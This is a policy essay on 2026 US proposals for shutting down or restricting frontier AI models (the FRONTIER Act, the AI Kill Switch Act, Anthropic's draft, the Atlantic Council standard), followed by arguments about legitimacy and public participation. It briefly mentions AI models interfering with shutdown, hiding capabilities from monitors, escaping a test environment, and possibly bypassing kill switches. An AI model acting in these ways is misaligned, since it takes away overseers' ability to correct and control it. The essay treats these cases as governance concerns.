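- Someone or something has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model has done something unintended that killed at least ten people or cost at least $100 million.
- It has hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
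- It has escaped control, for instance by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text would also cover a coding agent that deleted an embarrassing line from its own log. The order would have to be proportionate, so a court would probably not uphold a worldwide shutdown over a deleted line.

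A company could owe up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. It could petition the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review, and the petition would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company would have 60 days to take the case to the D.C. Circuit. The order would have no expiry date, which is a serious omission in an emergency power.

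The bill would not have covered the dispute over Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers had got round the safeguards deliberately and nobody claimed that the model was out of control. It might not even cover the break-in that prompted it. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that the bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applies.

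Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers only disclosure. It would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026).

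A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive regulation is in place. Under the ban, developers could not give even trusted partners access to such AI.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has made two different proposals. One is a draft bill it had been showing to lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but not suspend one itself. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model at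 all, and the bill would override some state laws.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is true only if officials can lawfully stop a release today, which is doubtful when the release is to ordinary users of a hosted model. But the draft would have removed the threat of another letter like Lutnick's, which was clearly in Anthropic's interest.

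There is also a reasonable case for putting a judge in charge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he conceded that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes (remarks collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). The Pentagon affair makes this worry plausible. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft.

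On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published something much more demanding. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it an early outline of possible legislation, with five principles:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models. The government could block a release, or internal use or training, if the risk was unacceptable.
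3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The second principle would be a true access rule, and it drops the October draft's requirement that the harm be imminent. It would also cover the developer's own staff, whom most access rules do not cover. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, also lists a safeguard that would let the government block a model only through "a defined administrative process". A bill would have to define that process, including how much evidence the government needs and who hears an appeal.

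Bullock called the essay very good but did not believe that Anthropic would lobby for the legislation it proposes. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he points out that the only federal bill the company had supported was its own October draft, which contained almost none of those proposals. Amodei wrote that he intended to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

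### The Atlantic Council's emergency standard

After Anthropic restored Fable 5, the Atlantic Council proposed a standard for emergency action against AI products already in wide use. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria, and Congress would then write them into law. The criteria would cover which capabilities lead to a review, how to tell a fault the developer can patch from a national emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal.

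The executive branch would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access. It would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would examine the model, and BIS could restrict it only if CAISI had made a written finding, so one body would judge the danger and another would close the service.

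The word "ongoing" weakens the Atlantic Council's standard. Officials could not find ongoing harm if they learned that a model could help someone attack the water supply but nobody had yet tried. The FRONTIER Act's wording, "present or impending" risk, covers this case better. The Atlantic Council's standard would have protected Anthropic in June, when officials disclosed no specific threat, but it would also protect a developer whose model was about to cause a disaster.

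The Atlantic Council also warns that, under any such law, companies may stop giving CAISI information if that information can lead to a shutdown. It therefore recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what companies volunteer.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Evidence needed | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Breach of duties, or systemic risk | Restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | None fixed | EU courts |
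| China's interim measures (in force) | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Public launch of a service that can influence opinion | Company must pass a security assessment | None fixed | General administrative law |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, AI Incident Reporting Act, Great American AI Act draft | Nobody can block a release under these | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing, then federal courts |
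| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | A covered incident | Secretary's determination that it occurred | None | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Amodei's outline | Government, agency left open | Unacceptable risk, or safety thresholds not met | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | A "defined administrative process" |
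| Atlantic Council's standard | BIS, on CAISI's finding | Broad, ongoing harm | Written finding under public criteria | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Process set out in the criteria |

The two House bills with emergency powers let only the developer appeal, so Legion, the company that sued over Fable 5, could not have requested a hearing under the FRONTIER Act or filed a petition under the Kill Switch Act. The Kill Switch Act does require the developer to notify users of an order as far as practicable.

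### Objections

The most common objection to a statute is that it will become outdated as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a future model trained with far fewer may be dangerous. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, replies that the bill does not prescribe a single testing method. It licenses competing auditors, who can improve their methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of an auditor whose work is poor.

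That answers the objection about testing, but not about which models the bill covers. The bill lets officials raise the computing threshold by rule, and its summary mentions no power to lower it. Officials could therefore exempt a harmless company but could not cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The EU's Act handles this better, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to update its definitions every year.

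Fathom itself wants the government to be able to act earlier than the FRONTIER Act allows, by making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out the same limit. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report need not involve harm, yet the secretary can act only on very large risks. Officials could read a worrying series of reports and have no emergency power to use.

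Another objection is that the leading companies will capture the regulators. Hot Air argues that Amodei's auditors and evaluators would come from a small group of people funded by Anthropic, its investors and its friends. Much of the article describes personal connections, which do not show that any particular evaluator would be lenient. But the concern about capture is fair, because under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would hire their own auditors. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government report on the auditors' independence. It also makes auditors immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model they approved causes a catastrophe, which gives them less reason to be careful.

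These bills mostly burden large companies more than small ones, whereas capture usually means that large companies use regulation to burden small ones. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, fear instead that, under Amodei's plan, companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

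The Kill Switch Act also faces a security objection. The CyberScoop article compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. If every large developer must keep a way to shut its models down, a hostile government might find and use it when banks and power grids depend on those models. Foreign customers might also avoid American AI that Washington can order shut down.

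The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for hosted models. The chip gave the government its own means of access, whereas this bill leaves the company in control of the switch, and any company that hosts a model can already shut it down. Foreign customers learned in June that Washington could cause a shutdown without a Kill Switch Act. The danger of disrupting essential services is more serious, and the bill directs the secretary to consider it, along with ways to move those services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

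A kill switch may also fail when it is most needed. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) mentions the concern that models may become capable enough to bypass one. A switch would also be useless against a model whose weights are public.

### After the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

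Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In September, Obernolte hoped to combine his bills for a House vote in December. The Democrats now have less reason to hurry, since they can probably get a stronger bill by waiting a month.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would pre-empt only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks, and its summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead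 without him.

It is unclear who in Congress will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a position on a joint House-Senate committee.

The president is the larger obstacle. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a potentially chilly response from the White House. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if no Democrat defected. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate under its present rules, so at least four Republicans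 would have to agree.

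## What would make an access rule legitimate

If Congress passes a law and officials use it to restrict a model, they will be acting legally. But a hospital that loses access could still ask what gave Congress, or anyone else, the right to decide. This is a question about legitimacy, the right to make rules for others.

### Legality, effectiveness and popularity

A law can be valid without being legitimate. South Africa's apartheid parliament passed laws that the country's courts enforced, although most of the people living under those laws could not vote.

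Effectiveness does not make an access rule legitimate either. The Commerce Department's June order cut off Fable 5's users within hours, which showed that the department had power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes effective authority, which people obey, from legitimate authority, which has the right to rule.

Popularity is easy to confuse with legitimacy because the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule. That belief helps explain why people obey, but it can be wrong. Even if four in five Americans had approved of barring foreigners from Fable 5, their approval alone would not have given the Canadian biologist in Boston a reason to accept the ban.

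A legitimate rule can also be a bad one. A town council may have the right to set a speed limit and still set it too high.

### Consent, results and procedure

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Scharpf (1998) says an argument for legitimacy must explain why people have a moral duty to obey decisions that go against their own preferences. He finds two such arguments in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. The first, input legitimacy, is that a decision binds people because it came from them, through consent or representation. The second, output legitimacy, is that it binds them because it serves their common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

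For an access rule, the input question is whether the people it binds had a say, directly or through representatives. The output question is mainly whether the rule prevents attacks without keeping a useful tool from too many people. But Scharpf also counts protection against officials who serve themselves and their clients as part of output. A list of partners that prevented many attacks would still fall short if officials had filled half of it with their friends' companies. In a later article in German, Scharpf gave output priority over input, because solving shared problems is the basic justification for having a government.

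Scharpf also worried about decisions that affect people outside the group that made them. The German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for the policy. The June order is an extreme case because it barred only people who cannot vote in American elections.

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third source of legitimacy, called throughput. It depends on whether the people who turn public demands into decisions are accountable, work openly and efficiently, and listen to organised groups outside government. The White House list of trusted partners does badly by this standard. A good procedure cannot make up for a harmful rule, but when the procedure is secret, outsiders have reason to doubt even a good rule, because they cannot tell whether officials chose well or were lucky.

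### Raz on authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by using your own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this "normal justification thesis" in full.

A security firm, for example, already has good reason to protect its clients and avoid helping attackers. Suppose CISA knows which flaws Russian hackers are using and the firm does not. The firm will probably serve those aims better by following CISA's instructions on what to leave out of a published report than by deciding for itself. On Raz's view, CISA then has authority over the firm on that question, and the firm should follow the instruction rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh. But CISA may have no authority over Anthropic on how to build a filter,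 if Anthropic understands filters better.

This is an attractive account of expert advice, but it may be incomplete as an account of political authority. Britain's AI Security Institute might understand a model's dangers better than Congress does, yet few Americans would think this gave it the right to close an American service. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers the objection that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. The philosopher Scott Hershovitz goes further in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, arguing that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

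Raz's account also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the account for this condition, but the condition is useful for thinking about secret lists. The university laboratory in New Mexico cannot see how officials choose partners, so it has no way to know whether their judgement is better than its own.

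### Power held at another's discretion

A different worry is that whoever decides on access has power over people even when she treats them well. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, which he defines in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices more or less at will, whether or not they ever do.

*A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos 2021), an imagined conversation based on Pettit's books, uses the example of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes. But nineteenth-century law gives him great power over her, so she is free only as long as he is willing to allow it. A firm that has used OpenAI's less restricted models for a year without trouble is in a similar position with that one tool, because OpenAI can end its access whenever it chooses.

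The comparison has limits because Pettit applies his serious complaint only to basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Losing Fable 5 for 18 days was a nuisance for a hobbyist, though Legion said it threatened the company's existence. Pettit accepts that the list of basic liberties changes with technology, so access to frontier models could join it if people came to need them to earn a living.

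A state cannot avoid interfering with people, so Pettit asks whether those who lose from a decision have good reason to think it was just tough luck. They do if the system would have reached the same decision without any official's hostility. A company that failed to meet a published criterion could have good reason to think this. Anthropic had no such reason after Judge Lin found that officials had punished it for its criticism. The New Mexico laboratory doesn't know enough to tell whether its loss was tough luck.

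The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a related complaint about private organisations. She uses "private government" for an authority that can give people orders and punish them while treating its decisions as none of their business, and her main example is the American workplace. An AI developer governs a much smaller part of a customer's life, but it also writes rules, watches for violations and closes accounts without having to explain itself. Anderson does not think freedom to leave solves the problem, because most workers who quit have to find another boss with much the same powers. Similarly, a security tester rejected by OpenAI can apply to Google, but Google will also decide as it pleases.

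### Should developers decide?

The argument for leaving access to developers has four premises:

1. A developer owns its model and may refuse to sell access to it.
2. It understands the model better than any official does.
3. It can change the rules within hours.
4. Customers who dislike its rules can leave, and the courts can make it pay for harm.

David Sacks has defended much of this. In June 2025 he said that "we've got to let the private sector cook", as FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China* reports. When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead, since nobody was stopping them. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that their companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish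 unpredictable models.

On expertise, Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-aligned group Build American AI. Leamer calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to think that government can regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agrees that officials often don't know what questions to ask. But he concludes that government must act urgently with the industry's help, which is different from letting the industry decide.

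The premise about leaving is the weakest. Sacks himself says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so a dissatisfied customer has only one alternative. A hospital hacked with one of their models may never have been a customer. Owning the model also doesn't entitle the developer to decide how much risk it may pose to others, just as a lorry's owner can decide who drives it but not how fast it may pass a school.

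Sacks's answer would be liability, because a developer that expects to pay for the hospital's losses has a reason to restrict its model without an official telling it to. But to recover those losses, the hospital would have to prove which model the hacker used and that a better filter would have stopped him. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the developer has.

Leaders of several AI developers say themselves that regulation is needed. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reposted Axios story, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that "there is no path forward without regulation". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that only law can ensure that every company complies. A developer that restricts its model when others don't may lose customers to them.

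### Should the president decide?

In September Trump declared that the only AI regulation the country needs is a "strong and smart president", according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. A fuller version of the argument has three premises. The first is that the government knows things it cannot publish, such as which flaws foreign spies have found. The second is that some dangers call for action within hours, which is possible for one office but too fast for 535 members of Congress. The third is that voters elect the president, so they can hold the decision-maker responsible.

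The premises about secrecy and speed are fairly strong. Raz's account also supports them, since a developer that cannot see the intelligence may well do better by following someone who can. But, as with the list of trusted partners, the fact that the evidence is secret does not justify keeping the procedure secret.

The premise about elections is harder to defend. Voters can hold a president responsible only for what they can see, and they cannot see the review framework or the list of partners. The Constitution also bars Trump from a third term. His defenders can reply that voters punished his party in November, when many said that AI and data centres had influenced their vote, but that result does not show whether they objected to the list of partners or to data centres near their homes.

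Voters also did not elect the people around the president. According to Hindustan Times, Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call in May to scrap an order for an extended review of new models, which surprised the chief of staff and the treasury secretary. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk later spoke to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Presidents have always taken advice, and this advice may have been good, but opponents who weren't part of these conversations had no chance to answer it.

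### Must a legislature decide?

The philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 that nobody can be subjected to another's political power "without his own consent". A modern version of his view leads to the conclusion that only a legislature may authorise access rules:

1. A government's access rule binds people who never agreed to it.
2. Nobody may bind others without their consent or a workable substitute for it.
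3. The best substitute available is a vote, after public argument, by representatives whom those people elected.

Courts ask whether Congress granted a power, and this argument gives a moral reason to care about the answer. It requires Congress to decide who picks the trusted partners and within what limits, but not to pick each partner itself.

Rozenshtein takes a similar position, arguing that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Some developers have asked for legislation too. Two days before the order on Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cyber, biological and other risks, as well as protection against political favouritism. Before the November election, leading senators from both parties were negotiating a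 bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article.

Critics can object that a vote is a poor substitute for consent, because someone who voted for the losing candidate has agreed to little, and a majority can ignore a minority for decades. Scharpf concedes that majority rule is justified only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare. Pettit replies that people don't have to agree with each law, but they do need general laws, independent courts and a real chance to contest decisions, so that losing is tough luck and not a sign that those in power are against them.

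That reply works less well for foreigners. The Canadian biologist arguably has more influence over Anthropic, which wants her subscription, than over Congress, which she can't vote for. This is a good reason to give foreign users a hearing and to negotiate with their governments, but not to prefer the president, since she can't vote in presidential elections either.

Legislatures are also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Their slowness doesn't refute any of the premises, because a slow legislature is no less representative than a fast one. But acting on the argument would mean long delays, unless the legislature grants some powers before anyone needs them.

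### Should an independent expert body decide?

Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI safety agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. In June Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal with one OpenAI made eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release. OpenAI's version gives the evaluator less power, so it needs less justification but also offers less protection.

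The first argument for such a body is that a model's danger is mostly a technical question, which experts with no election to win and no product to sell should answer more honestly than politicians or developers. Democracies already work this way in other fields. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, report Scharpf's point that advanced democracies delegate central banking, criminal prosecution and much technical administration.

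However, the choice of who gets access is only partly technical. An expert may be able to estimate how much a model raises the chance of an attack on a water company, but she cannot calculate whether the benefit to biologists' research justifies that risk, or whether a bank in Kansas should get access before a laboratory in New Mexico. Supporters of leaving access decisions to experts can answer that the legislature should settle these questions and let experts apply its answers, much as a central bank pursues a goal that politicians have set.

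This is a good answer, but it makes the experts' authority depend on the legislature's. Schmidt argues that people accept national independent bodies because they operate in the "shadow of politics", meaning that elected politicians created them and can change them or their decisions. She is more critical of the European Union's independent bodies, whose decisions are almost impossible to reverse. Even with a very capable staff, an AI agency that neither Congress nor a court could overrule would have the same problem.

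Sacks objects to the whole idea. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him on a proposed regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. He says Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind support the proposal. Sacks calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that China will win while models wait to be tested. This is mainly an objection to a slow agency. Aircraft approvals do take years, and a model delayed that long would be obsolete, but a legislature can set deadlines.

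### Regulatory capture

Sacks also complains that the result would be regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the regulators or rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. If the same happened in AI, a legislature or expert body would appear to speak for the public while protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors.

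Sacks has made this charge since October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The dispute seems to have begun with Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many makers of small custom models cannot. Townhall's columnist adds that Amodei asked for audits and said nothing about liability. An audit costs about the same whether or not the product does harm, while liability grows with the damage.

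In reply to the 2025 accusation, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that simple rules could include thresholds to protect startups. The FRONTIER Act has such thresholds, which address much of Sacks's point about small models. But a growing startup would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The Townhall column's point about liability is also fair, though Congress could require audits and keep developers liable.

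Sacks also worries that evaluators will be too friendly to developers. He says that METR, which Amodei has named as a suitable outside evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer, and would set up a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. The White House accord has no such system.

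A rule is not bad just because a company has selfish reasons for wanting it. Airlines profit when passengers trust aircraft inspections, and the inspections still save lives. A bill's provisions on who pays, who is exempt and who appoints the inspectors are better evidence of whether it favours the big laboratories than guesses about Amodei's motives.

The capture objection also does not favour the status quo. Companies can influence a president by phone more easily than they can influence a public hearing, and the chief executives who stalled the industry-funded regulator had an obvious interest in avoiding one. Sacks's own venture firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI startups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, though this does not refute his arguments.

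### Should anyone restrict access?

The most radical view is that nobody should choose who may use these models. It holds that whoever controls access gains power over everyone else, that nobody can be trusted with such power for long, and that widespread access lets people defend themselves. On this view, concentrated access is therefore more dangerous than misuse.

Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen have both argued for parts of this. In November Sacks predicted that a federal department with the power to approve models would demand changes over "disinformation" and that the result would be a "surveillance and censorship state". PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) reports Andreessen's recollection that Biden officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", though he said he was partly paraphrasing.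 Neither man opposes every restriction, and Sacks defended the June order on Fable 5.

Pettit's theory supports the premise about power, because a government that can cut off its critics' access has power over them even if it never does so. But private individuals can dominate people too. A hacker with an unfiltered model may be able to interfere with a hospital whenever he likes, even though the hospital has the same model, because the hospital may have only one computer technician, with little time to spend on defence.

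One argument against restricting access is that attackers will get comparable models anyway, perhaps within a year, while governments rarely give up a power once they have it. This is a strong argument against a permanent list of approved users but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks, which may be all defenders need to fix the worst flaws.

The argument is also weaker against a filter than against a list. If Anthropic stops every customer from writing exploits, no bank gains an advantage over another. The filter would not remove concentrated power completely, because Anthropic's own engineers might still have the unfiltered model.

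### An excellent list from an unaccountable official

Suppose an official whom nobody can question or dismiss secretly picks 100 trusted partners to get early access to an AI model. She chooses very well. Her list includes a small group of programmers whose free software runs in thousands of hospitals, and they fix nearly every serious flaw in that software before the public gets the model.

In another country the legislature sets the criteria, and a board applies them in public, gives reasons and hears appeals. But the board chooses badly. It admits famous banks that already have excellent security and overlooks the programmers, and hackers shut down dozens of hospitals.

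The official easily beats the board on this year's results, but the board does better on representation and procedure. Raz's test is harder to apply, because it depends on who is likely to choose well, and one excellent list could be luck. If the official chose better year after year, a hospital would have reason to follow her, but her secrecy would make it hard for the hospital to find out. For Pettit, the official's partners are in Nora's position, because they have everything they want but the official could change her mind and take it away.

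The case also divides the supporters of the five arguments:

- Those who trust developers could accept the official if she worked for one, since a bad list would cost her employer customers.
- Those who trust the president could not defend her, because their case depends on an elected head who can dismiss her.
- Those who insist on a legislature would choose the board.
- Those who trust experts would admire her judgement, but would need politicians to be able to overrule her.
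- Those who want no restrictions would reject both lists, and would probably fear hers more because nobody can abolish it.

The board has a stronger claim to be obeyed than the official, even though her list is better. The programmers can appeal to the board and show it what it missed, but nobody can do anything if the official's judgement gets worse. The board could also copy her list if it learned of it.

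This is little comfort to patients in the hospitals that the hackers shut down. The board's open hearings are a good reason to defer to it despite some bad choices, but they would stop being one if it made equally bad choices every year. The legislature should then replace the board.

### A dangerous capability on a Friday

Researchers discover that a public model will give any user a working method for shutting down water treatment plants. The legislature returns in a month. The developer thinks the researchers are exaggerating and refuses to act.

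| Who should decide | What the argument permits that evening | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer may block the method, but nobody may force it to | As long as the developer likes |
| The president | An order to the developer | No fixed limit |
| The legislature | Persuasion, and any emergency powers it granted earlier | Until those powers expire |
| An expert body | A suspension, if the body already has that power | Until it has tested the model and a fix |
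| Nobody | A public warning, and perhaps a block that applies to every user | Until the plants have protected themselves |

Leaving the decision to the developer looks like the worst option here, because the people who drink the water never agreed to rely on the developer's judgement. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks defended the June order as a reluctant last resort, which suggests that he accepts this point in practice.

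The president's argument from speed is strongest on the Friday evening, weakens every day after that, and fails once Congress has had time to meet and vote. The US Constitution lets a president summon Congress on extraordinary occasions, so its absence excuses acting alone only for a short time. When the Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was away, and Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and authorised detention without trial on his own authority. He called Congress back for 4 July and asked for its approval. Congress approved his military measures that August but did not pass a statute on detention until 1863, which shows how long an interim power can last when nobody sets an end date.

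Requiring a statute in every case means accepting a month of possible attacks if the legislature granted no powers beforehand. A more reasonable version of this requirement would let officials act temporarily on the legislature's behalf. They could do what it would almost certainly approve, but would have to report their action and reasons at once, and stop if it disagreed. That might justify an order lasting a month, plus a few weeks for debate, which is roughly the 45-day limit in the FRONTIER Act.

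The harder problem arises if the legislature returns and does nothing. This is quite likely, because Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, as Ya Libnan notes, although leaders of the largest laboratories wanted one. If the order continued by default, officials would gain a permanent power because legislators had failed to agree, and a president could veto any bill to end it. If the order lapsed, the method might become available again.

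Letting it lapse is the better rule. By then the developer would have had more than a month to block the method, and the water companies just as long to protect their plants. If the danger were still serious, officials could take their evidence to the legislature and ask for a vote. De Mooy similarly suggests that the White House's review framework should expire or need renewal if officials repeatedly fail to report on it, which would return the question to the legislature.

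An emergency also justifies some kinds of access rule better than others. It can justify blocking the dangerous method for everyone, and perhaps closing the whole model if the developer cannot block only the method. It gives officials much less reason to choose 100 companies to use the model before anyone else. The water companies are an exception, since they may need the method to test their own plants, but anyone could identify them from the nature of the danger.

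The real order on Fable 5 was short enough to pass this test. It does worse on reasons and scope. By Anthropic's account it gave no specifics, and it covered far more than the reported flaw.

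## Public participation in access rules

Elections give people some influence over who makes the rules, but one vote every two years has to cover every subject at once. Public participation gives people outside government a part in a particular decision while officials are still making it. Suppose CISA is deciding which water utilities should get a new model early. The utilities' staff and customers could take part to four different degrees:

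- Being informed: CISA publishes its plan, and they can read it.
- Being consulted: CISA asks for their views before it decides, but can ignore them.
- Being answered: CISA also has to reply, explaining which arguments it accepted and why it rejected the others.
- Sharing the decision: CISA cannot go ahead without their agreement, which they might give through a vote or through seats on a board.

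This is a simpler version of the "ladder" of participation that Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on urban programmes, published in 1969. She classed consultation on its own as tokenism because it gives people no assurance that anyone will listen. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adapts her ladder to AI in four tiers. At the bottom, people are merely consumers who can give feedback or complain, like OpenAI's customers. At the top, communities hold formal authority, for instance through citizens' assemblies and enforceable audit rights. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of AI governance, similarly treats holding a consultation and explaining how officials handled the comments as separate achievements.

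### What outsiders could see and say in 2026

Contracts, executive orders, voluntary accords and letters to a single company can all take effect without a comment period. The public therefore had a very small part in the events of 2026.

| Event | What outsiders could read | How they could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners (April) | The announcement, with the main partners' names | No formal channel |
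| Executive Order 14409 (June) | The full text, after Trump had signed it | No formal channel |
| Order on Fable 5 (June) | Anthropic's statement, then press reports about the letter | Open letters, questions from members of Congress, a lawsuit |
| GPT-5.6 preview (June) | OpenAI's announcement, without the partners' names | No formal channel |
| Review framework and list of partners (August) | An announcement that the framework was finished | A request for the records, which the government refused |
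| White House accord (September) | The one-page text | No formal channel |

Outsiders were at most told about access decisions, usually afterwards. By contrast, the Federal Register text of the June order gives developers a part in designing the review framework and choosing the trusted partners, but gives hospitals and researchers no such role. The Ethical Tech Project named broader input as one of three things the process lacked.

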